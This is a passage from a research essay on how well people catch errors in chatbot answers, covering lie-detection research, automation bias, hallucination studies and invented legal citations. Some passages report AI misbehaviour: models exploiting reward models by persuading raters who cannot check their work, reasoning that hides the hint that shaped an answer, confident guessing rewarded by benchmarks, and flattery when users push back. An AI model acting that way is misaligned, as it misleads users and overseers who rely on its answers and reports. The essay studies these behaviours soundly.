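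They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the story questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and they found no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. When they restored only the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the exploitation did not return. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

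Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that shortened inputs are common outside the richest labs. They had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The paper presented its method as ordinary practice without mentioning either choice, so the critics are right that it can't show what RLHF normally does. The human results still show what happened to people's judgment when a model had learned to win approval from a rater who couldn't check its work. Scalable oversight is needed for this situation, although giving the right answer will often be the easiest way for a capable model with the full documents to persuade people.

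### Why experience with one model may mislead

Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One indicates when it is uncertain, while the other always guesses. The second model scores higher on most current tests.

How much a reader should trust a confident answer depends on whether the model guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and only one guesses at the rest. If nearly all its guesses are wrong, it gives almost 30 false answers, while the cautious model gives only its 70 correct ones. Both could sound equally confident, and a reader who had learned to trust the cautious model would then trust the guesser far too much. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two.

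The tone of an answer can help people judge its accuracy if the model usually declines questions it can't answer correctly, but it is nearly useless if the model usually answers them anyway. People learn roughly how far to trust a colleague over months of working together. Someone who switches between chatbots, or whose chatbot changes with an update, has to start learning again, often without realizing it.

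### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Comparing several answers to the same question may reveal an error even when the wording of a single answer does not. Moscovitch suggested comparing a confabulating patient's story with what the patient said on another day. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much repeated answers vary in meaning, relies on a similar comparison. A model that is guessing often guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did about the birthday. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

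In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many errors repeat in this way. They asked four small open models each trivia question three times, then sorted the questions that a model got wrong every time. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, though he plays football. They call this a "ghost" error. Asked who composed the music for *The Mission*, it gave three different wrong answers, which they call "flickering".

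Disagreement between samples separated flickering errors from correct answers with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.96. For ghost errors, the AUCs were between 0.34 and 0.55, about as good as guessing or worse. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap results from their method. They defined ghost errors as those on which the samples agreed, so a detector based on disagreement was bound to miss them.

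They therefore kept the same two groups and tried measures that didn't reuse the definition, such as how much the wording of the full responses varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. These measures still used the same three responses that had defined the groups. A stricter test on one model used separate responses for sorting and scoring, and the gap remained on two question sets but nearly disappeared on the third. Errors that repeat are probably harder to detect than errors that change, but the difference is smaller than the first figures suggest.

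The models also differed in the kind of error they made. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors of three models but only 16% to 30% of those of the fourth, Dream. All these shares fell when the researchers used a stricter test of whether two answers meant the same thing. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, a model called LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. LLaDA's internal confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either, averaging about 0.95 for both on the trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues had found a useful confidence signal inside other models, but the LLaDA result means readers can't assume that every model has one for its wording to express.

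Some errors may barely show in the wording because the model has the facts but fails to use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one detail, which fitted only one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. They also asked two separate questions to test whether each model knew the facts behind that detail. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have benefited from Gemini's role in helping to write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 23.9% of the time, and in about 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly.

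Hu and colleagues then tested automatic detectors on the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy, which uses no outside evidence, did little better than chance. Its AUC was 0.53, compared with an average of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' original tests. A detector given both scientists' full profiles as outside evidence reached 0.99.

Arguing with a chatbot about a suspect answer is a poor substitute for sampling it again. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. *Correction or Manipulation?* found that other models give way under pressure, even when the user is mistaken.

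### Explanations that don't match the reasoning

People often ask a chatbot to explain its answer, and the explanation may itself be fabricated. Such explanations are the closest AI parallel to the plausible but mistaken reasons shoppers gave Nisbett and Wilson for choosing a pair of stockings.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text and its actual method from practice at predicting answers. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also seemed to rely on general beliefs about why people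 do things when they explained their own behavior.

The answer was correct, so a false account of the reasoning doesn't always mean a false conclusion. A false account is more worrying when the real reason is a bad one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have been wrong.

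These are older models, and their reasoning text had some value. Palod and colleagues' participants judged R1's answers at least as well with the full text as without it. But Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. With GPT-4o mini, the share of answers containing empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percentage points and the share containing paltering by 11.5. A step-by-step explanation can help a reader who is able to check the steps, but it is much less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

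### Putting doubt back into the wording

If training broke the link between wording and accuracy, different training might restore it. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests. Each question would state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

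p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing at 80% confidence loses a point on average. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula makes it 3.) Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of fabrication would carry little weight against dozens that reward guessing.

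Readers respond to expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers themselves, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These results are consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helps.

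This is good evidence against the strongest form of the second view, that an AI's wording can't be informative. It also shows that readers already know how to respond to an honest hedge, though they can't tell from a single answer whether a hedge is honest. A developer could add "I'm not sure" to every answer, or train a model to hedge only on the questions that tests are likely to include, and the hedges would look the same as honest ones.

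Commercial pressure may also discourage accurate hedging. If raters keep preferring confident answers, a developer who trains a model to admit ignorance may lose users to one who doesn't.

Accurate hedging would also help least when a model repeats the same error. If it answers "baseball" every time it is asked for a little-known athlete's sport, there is no disagreement among its samples to report. It could learn to hedge that answer only if training had taught it how often it is wrong about such athletes.

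## The view that knowledge and checking decide what is caught

On the third view, people catch most errors either because the claim conflicts with something they already know or because they compare it with something outside the text. Even if the chatbot sounded sure, a reader who had heard of Masahito Noto would immediately reject "baseball" as his sport, and anyone else could find the mistake by looking him up.

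We can write the view as a formula. Let k be the share of a chatbot's errors that conflict with something the reader knows, p the chance that she checks a claim when she doesn't know, and s the chance that a check exposes an error. Then

share of errors caught = k + (1 − k) × p × s

Suppose a reader can spot one error in ten from what she already knows, and nine in ten when she checks. If she checks one claim in five, she catches 26% of the errors. If she checks four in five, she catches 75%. On this view, an answer's hedging, detail and length can matter only by changing which claims she checks.

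### How people discover lies in everyday life

The best human evidence for this view concerns lies. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they discovered it. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises the answers. Third parties exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unprompted confessions 8%, while others came out through a combination of these. The students discovered only 15% of the lies immediately, and took more than a week to discover 40%. About 2% of the students had relied only on the liar's words or manner.

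Later studies mostly agree. Masip and Sánchez combined several of them in *How People Really Suspect Lies* (2019) and found that people mentioned the speaker's behaviour for about 16% of discovered lies and other information for more than 80%. But the method favours hard evidence, because people can recall only the lies they discovered, and when asked how they discovered one, they will naturally name whatever proved it.

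Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, avoided some of the problems of memory by having 25 students keep a diary of every lie they detected over ten weeks, 67 in all. The students discovered 61% of the lies without having suspected anything, as someone might on finding a photograph of a friend at a party on a night she had claimed to be studying. In these cases, 83% of the giveaways were something other than the speaker's behaviour. However, nobody confirmed that the statements were lies, and the students detected 43% of them within ten minutes, a much larger share than in the 2002 study.

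One study found the opposite pattern. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Of the 26 who described a particular lie, 81% mentioned behaviour and 73% mentioned outside information. The first question may have led them to think of behaviour, since all 26 had answered it with behavioural cues. But an earlier study asked the questions in the same order and found that outside information was more common, so question order can't be the whole explanation.

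Outside information also helped in experiments, which don't depend on what people recall. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight in which observers who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, observers were right 51% of the time when they saw only the speaker, 97% when they knew only whether the speaker had an incentive to lie, and 76% when they had both. The incentive almost always showed whether the speaker was lying in that experiment, and watching the speaker distracted people from it.

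Knowledge can also make a check unnecessary. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch adults about fraud, and 958 described an attempt that had not fooled them. Of those 958 people, 69% had recognised the fraud from what they knew about such schemes, and only 8% had looked for more information. People who relied on knowledge were less likely to have become victims, while those who looked for information were more likely, perhaps because people investigate only the offers that have already partly convinced them. In a different setting, *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* found that people judged honesty better when they gave more weight to how likely the claimed outcome was.

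These findings should carry over to honest mistakes more easily than findings about nervousness or guilt. A photograph or a witness contradicts a false statement whether or not the speaker believes it. The same is true of a chatbot's statements, although the user rarely has a friend who knows the facts and can correct the chatbot's errors.

### Questioning with the evidence in hand

Police interviewers can use outside information more deliberately. In the strategic use of evidence, a technique developed by Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues, the interviewer lets the suspect tell her story and asks about the matters the evidence covers before revealing that evidence. A thief who doesn't know that a witness saw her in the shop may deny having been there, while an innocent customer has little reason to.

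In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues trained half of 82 Swedish police recruits in the technique. Each recruit interviewed one mock suspect and judged whether the suspect was lying. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Recruits | Liars judged to be lying | Truth-tellers judged to be lying | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Trained | 86% | 15% | 2.10 | 0.93 |

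The untrained recruits did about as well as people who judge false memories from the account alone. The trained recruits did far better than any group of judges described so far, although each row is based on only 41 interviews. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) reviewed later experiments in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* and found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers reveal it late or gradually. They also found signs that small studies had exaggerated some effects.

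The technique requires an interviewer who already has evidence, and people often ask a chatbot because they have none. A reader can ask a few questions she knows the answers to, but a model that gets those right may still be wrong about the rest. The technique also relies on liars trying to avoid incriminating facts, which sincerely mistaken witnesses don't do. Comparing the statement with the evidence is the part that carries over to chatbots.

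### What people miss when a machine is usually right

If checking decides what people catch, it matters whether they keep checking. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on pilots and plant operators, who have worked with mostly reliable machines for decades. Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough because it seems reliable. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged and to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

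In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments on a simulated flight. Students whose computer aid failed to flag certain events noticed 59% of them, while students with no aid noticed 97%, even though the instruments showed both groups everything they needed. In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people did several tasks at once while an automatic system monitored an aircraft's engines. They noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. People who had nothing else to do monitored the engines well in both conditions, but many people use chatbots to free their attention for other things.

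People who do look can still miss what is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues traced most of this effect to the searchers' criterion for deciding that a target was present. When targets were rare, searchers could distinguish pictures with a target from those without about as well as when targets were common, but they were more willing to answer that there was none.

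Both lines of research predict that readers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI becomes more accurate. Complacency lowers p, because readers whose checks keep confirming the answer will stop checking. Because of the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss rare targets), even readers who examine every claim will miss a larger share of the false ones. k may also fall, if better models get the familiar facts right and the remaining errors concern matters that fewer readers know about. But none of these experiments involved reading, and their results may not apply to it, because a false sentence may look just like a true one, whereas a tool in a picture is usually obvious once someone looks straight at it.

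### Why doubt pays less as errors become rarer

Suppose a reader checks only the claims she doubts, and that she judges them as well as the students who read descriptions of the yield sign. She doubts 59% of false claims and 40% of true ones. If b is the base rate, then

share of doubted claims that are false = 0.59b / (0.59b + 0.40(1 − b))

Here are the results for 1,000 claims.

| | 2% of claims false | 20% of claims false |
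|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 200 |
| False claims she doubts | 12 | 118 |
| True claims she doubts | 392 | 320 |
| Share of doubted claims that are false | 3% | 27% |
| Checks for each error found | 34 | 4 |

Her ability to tell true from false is the same in both columns, but her doubts are correct much less often in the first. If each check takes two minutes, she spends about 7 minutes on each error she finds when 20% of claims are false, and more than an hour when 2% are. Unless the errors she would miss are serious, she might reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time. A fall in checking therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lapse of attention.

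The students who supplied these rates knew that half the descriptions were suggested. Someone who expects few errors will probably doubt fewer claims. With the same d′ of 0.48, a reader who doubted 5% of true claims would doubt about 12% of false ones. If 2% of claims were false, she would check 51 claims in 1,000 and find two or three of the 20 errors.

She would still believe fewer falsehoods than she did with the worse model. When 200 claims in 1,000 were false and she doubted 59% of the false ones, she believed the other 82. With the better model, she believes about 18. She is more likely to miss each remaining error, but there are far fewer of them. Whether she is safer depends on how much harm the remaining errors do.

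### What people say about checking

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how they checked its results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% that described always checking. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine. One person who didn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

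*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports similar answers from 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. 38% said they always verified the chatbot's answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. About two-thirds had noticed a fabrication, and 58% of those said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. A few relied on intuition or common sense.

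Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed computer engineering students for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* and received 96 useful comments on how the students identified fabrications. Of these, 46% described some form of verification, and the rest described judging an answer by how it read. Some students distrusted answers for being too detailed and others for being too general. Of the comments about verification, 30% described going back to the same model, for instance by asking for a source or asking again, which misses any error that the model repeats. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT wrongly said it was.

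These figures are weak evidence of how many claims people check, because someone who looks up one answer a month can truthfully say she checks sometimes. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without verifying it. That result is compatible with Kelley's 75%, because the same person can check some answers and not others. People may also overstate how careful they are. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified AI output and then mentioned accepting its summaries uncritically.

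### What people do with wrong answers

Experiments can show what people do, though many measure how much people rely on an AI rather than whether they check its output. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded.

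| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column, calculated from the size of the prize, gives the bid of someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings. People lowered their bids in response to errors, but by only 6 cents when the calculated drop was 20. They undervalued the most reliable tool the most. Some may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, or disliked the risk of losing money. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference.

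Anthis and colleagues told participants how often the tool had failed. In ordinary use, a person learns only of the errors she catches. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and she catches 26% of its errors, she will think it is wrong about 5% of the time. She will then see less reason to check, and will catch even fewer errors.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied what happens when people aren't told about the errors. In the three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles designed so that the first answer to come to mind is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly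 and others incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people with a chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Those who consulted it followed about 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved people's scores but did not remove the effect.

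Participants could check an answer to such a puzzle with a little arithmetic, without a search engine or an expert. Some would have got the puzzles wrong anyway, but the 15-point drop means that others missed puzzles they could have solved alone. This supports the idea that errors get through because people don't check, and it shows that knowing enough to catch an error doesn't help unless the reader uses that knowledge. Checking a factual claim usually requires an outside source, and Nahar and colleagues have tested what happens when readers can search the web.

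### What prompts a check

Nobody checks every claim. If people choose which ones to check by their wording, then cues still determine what they catch, and the third view differs only in placing that influence at an earlier stage. Eric Novotny and colleagues made this argument about lies in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (2017). They asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Only 1% of the first group cited the speaker's behaviour alone, compared with 43% of the second. Novotny and colleagues concluded that behaviour often makes people suspicious, and that they then look for proof.

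In their re-examination, Masip and Sánchez accept that behaviour plays a larger part in suspicion than in discovery, but they point out that it didn't play the largest part even in suspicion. In the same experiment, 57% of the students who had suspected a lie mentioned information other than behaviour, such as physical evidence or a conflict with what they knew. So a reader's knowledge can prompt a check as well as make one unnecessary. People discovered most of the lies in the diary study without having suspected them first.

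Some people do decide whether to check an AI's answer by how it looks. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked when a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until something seems wrong may never check output whose errors are hard to spot.

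In the base-rate example, the reader's cues are so weak that how many claims she checks matters more than which ones she chooses. When 2% of claims are false, she checks the 404 claims she doubts and finds 12 of the 20 errors. She would have found about 8 by checking 404 claims at random, so her doubts help her find about 50% more. She would find all 20 if she checked every claim and every check worked.

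She can also choose what to check without looking for cues in the text. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they checked according to the consequences a mistake would have for them, and company policy required one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents to check every response. People discover other errors when they act on them. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students received code for a small electronic device that looked correct but didn't work when tested. A false date in a summary may never be tested this way, and a false citation may be tested only after it has done harm. The airline's lawyers looked for *Varghese* because they had to answer the court paper that cited it.

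## Which AI errors people catch and which they miss

All three views predict that people will miss many AI errors, but differ on which ones. The table gives each view's prediction for six kinds of error.

| Kind of error | If the human findings carry over | If wording says little about accuracy | If knowledge and checking decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring falsehood | Mostly caught, because it sounds implausible | Missed if the tone is assured | Caught by readers who know the subject |
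| Small, plausible falsehood | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Missed unless someone checks |
| Invented citation | Mostly missed, because detail persuades | Mostly missed, because it looks real | Caught when someone looks it up |
| Code bug | Missed if the explanation is confident | Missed if the code looks tidy | Caught if a test exposes it |
| Reasoning slip in a specialist field | Missed by most readers, including experts | Missed if the argument is fluent | Caught by experts, missed by others |
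| Omission | Missed, because nothing sounds false | Missed, because no wording gives it away | Caught by readers who know what belongs there |

The first two sets of predictions are nearly the same because both assume that readers judge an answer by how it sounds. Comparing kinds of error can therefore do little to distinguish those two views, but it can show whether knowledge and checking matter more than how an answer sounds.

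### Glaring and subtle falsehoods

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether people catch large fabrications more often than small ones. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one true, one with a small fabrication and one with a large one. For a question about the sun's colour when seen from space, the true answer was white, the small fabrication was pale violet, and the large one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies had closely guarded the colour as a secret.

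The 419 participants, all in the United States, each rated six answers of each kind from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Small fabrications detected | 25% | 32% |
| Large fabrications detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

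Nahar and colleagues say that detection rates without a warning were at or below chance, but as with Shaw's observers, hit rates alone can't show that. Across both groups, people recognised 72% of the true answers, so they rejected at most 28%. They caught 53% of the large fabrications, which shows they could tell some of these from true answers, but only 29% of the small ones. They still rated the small fabrications 3.2 on average, well below the 4.0 for true answers, so they must have noticed some difference.

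The warning made people more sceptical of the fabrications without lowering their ratings of true answers. Schooler and colleagues' hints had a similar effect on people judging descriptions of the yield sign. The warning's effect fits the prediction that hints help modestly, although the hints listed specific differences to look for, whereas the warning only mentioned that errors were possible. Readers apparently had some grounds for doubt but didn't use them until prompted, as Levine's truth-default theory would suggest.

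When participants were asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be fabricated, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. These reasons are mostly about content rather than style, which supports the third view. But people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson found with shoppers choosing stockings.

Results also depend heavily on the material. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-recording study, 27 people judged 120 items each and got 84% right. They did best when the AI had made up a relation between things and worst when it had made up an attribute of one thing, though the differences were small. If half the items were false and people had no bias, 84% would mean a d′ of about 2, far higher than in any of the false-memory experiments.

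### What a web search adds

The warning experiment didn't give people a way to check the answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people in the United States nine answers each, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Each set was again divided equally between true answers, small fabrications and large ones. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

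| What people had | Rating of true answers | Small fabrications | Large fabrications | AUC, small | AUC, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Answer and three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The AUC columns are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming that ratings follow bell curves. The values are probably too high for a single answer, because each person's score is an average over three answers of the same kind, and averages vary less than single ratings.

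Without a search, people detected small fabrications about as poorly as listeners detect sincere false memories, but they detected large fabrications much better. The carry-over view predicts this difference, but so does the view that detection depends on what people already know, since more people know that the sun isn't green than could rule out a faint violet.

Searching helped with both kinds, but people still rated small fabrications above the middle of the scale, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. These participants had a p close to 1 in the formula for the share of errors caught, because the experiment gave them the results or made them search. Their s, the chance that a check exposes an error, must have been well below the nine in ten assumed earlier. This is a problem for any version of the third view that treats checking as almost certain to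 work. But some of the high ratings may have been fair, because an answer with one false detail is still partly accurate.

People in all three groups were less confident in their ratings of small fabrications than in their other ratings, which suggests that they sensed a problem they couldn't identify. Participants who enjoyed analytical thinking were more confident throughout, but they were better than others only at spotting large fabrications.

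Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the group without search results did. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust an AI's evidence when it confirms the AI's answer. Both groups with search results also rated the AI less favourably overall, so a company that helps users find errors may make its product less popular.

### How natural errors may differ

The fabrications in both experiments were written for the research. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that such fabrications inevitably differ from those that arise in ordinary use. They selected 400 real conversations from 2023 and had trained annotators label the 800 answers. The annotators found errors in 251 answers (31.4%): 157 contradicted known facts, 85 didn't fit what the user had asked and 9 conflicted with something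 else in the conversation. More than a third of the faulty answers therefore had a problem that looking up facts might not reveal.

Natural errors could be easier or harder to catch than the experimental ones. Phrases about guarded secrets make a large fabrication sound suspicious, and natural errors would seldom contain them. Nahar and colleagues also excluded obscure topics, on which models are more likely to be wrong and readers are less likely to know the right answer. On the other hand, they designed the small fabrications to escape immediate notice, while natural errors can be absurd. Two-thirds of the answers in both experiments were false, far more than users ordinarily see, so participants had more reason than usual to doubt them.

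### Harder questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that people who saved effort by checking only answers to hard questions would have missed many errors by the models of the time. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They scored each question's difficulty as the percentage of people they expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, for example, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

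The models made more errors on harder questions, but they also failed at some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Early models often avoided a question by refusing or giving an irrelevant reply, which readers could easily recognise as a failure. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told Nature, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

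In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. According to Nature's news report, people mistook wrong answers for right ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and difficult questions. The researchers found no range of easy questions on which either the models were reliably right or people reliably noticed their errors.

Wout Schellaert, another of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users "is not the solution". That is too sweeping, since even when people accepted 40% of the wrong answers, they didn't accept most of them. Some answers are also much easier to check than others. It is easy to see that "quoting" uses all the letters of "ngiotuq", but most people would need a map and population figures to confirm the largest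 city within 27 km of Toronto.

The models in this study are now obsolete, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. But readers still struggle to catch errors on questions beyond their own ability, even with newer models. Palod and colleagues' participants could barely tell DeepSeek R1's right exam answers from its wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

### Invented citations in court

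A legal citation is one of the easiest claims to check, since anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case. An invented case also looks much like a real one, with plausible parties, a court and a date. If people judge citations by appearance, they should miss invented ones almost everywhere. If detection depends on checking, people should miss an invented citation until someone looks it up.

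The latter happened with *Varghese*, which looked as convincing to the lawyers who exposed it as to the lawyer who filed it. Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI had invented. The database had 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

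We can't calculate from these figures what share of invented citations people catch, because the database contains only those that someone caught. The 2,334 decisions imply about 2,600 filings with invented material if courts and opposing lawyers catch 90% of such filings, and more than 23,000 if they catch 10%. Surveys have the same limitation, because users can't report errors they didn't notice. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants said of AI fabrications, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

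Charlotin's database shows that invented citations can get past professionals whose job is to examine them. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

Subtler errors seem to come to light less often. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a May 2026 copy of the database, 42 involved something wholly invented, usually a case. Six involved only false quotations from real cases or misleading descriptions of them, and the other two entries gave no details. Chatbots may simply invent cases more often than they misdescribe them. But an invented case is also easier to catch, because a search won't find it, while catching a misleading description requires reading the decision. Shoufan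 and Esmaeil's students likewise mentioned wrong or invented sources more often than any other problem with AI answers.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained in January 2026 that their opponents' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants noticed that too, but they were already looking for errors and had a strong motive to read the cases themselves.

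The number of decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases. He may be right, especially as lawyers are using AI more. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the count would also fall if more lawyers checked their citations before filing, if judges stopped mentioning fabrications, or if the remaining errors were harder to notice.

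The latest figures are probably incomplete as well. If the quarterly counts go by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. That is 232 more than the database contained in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added many of them after that.

### Invented citations in conference papers

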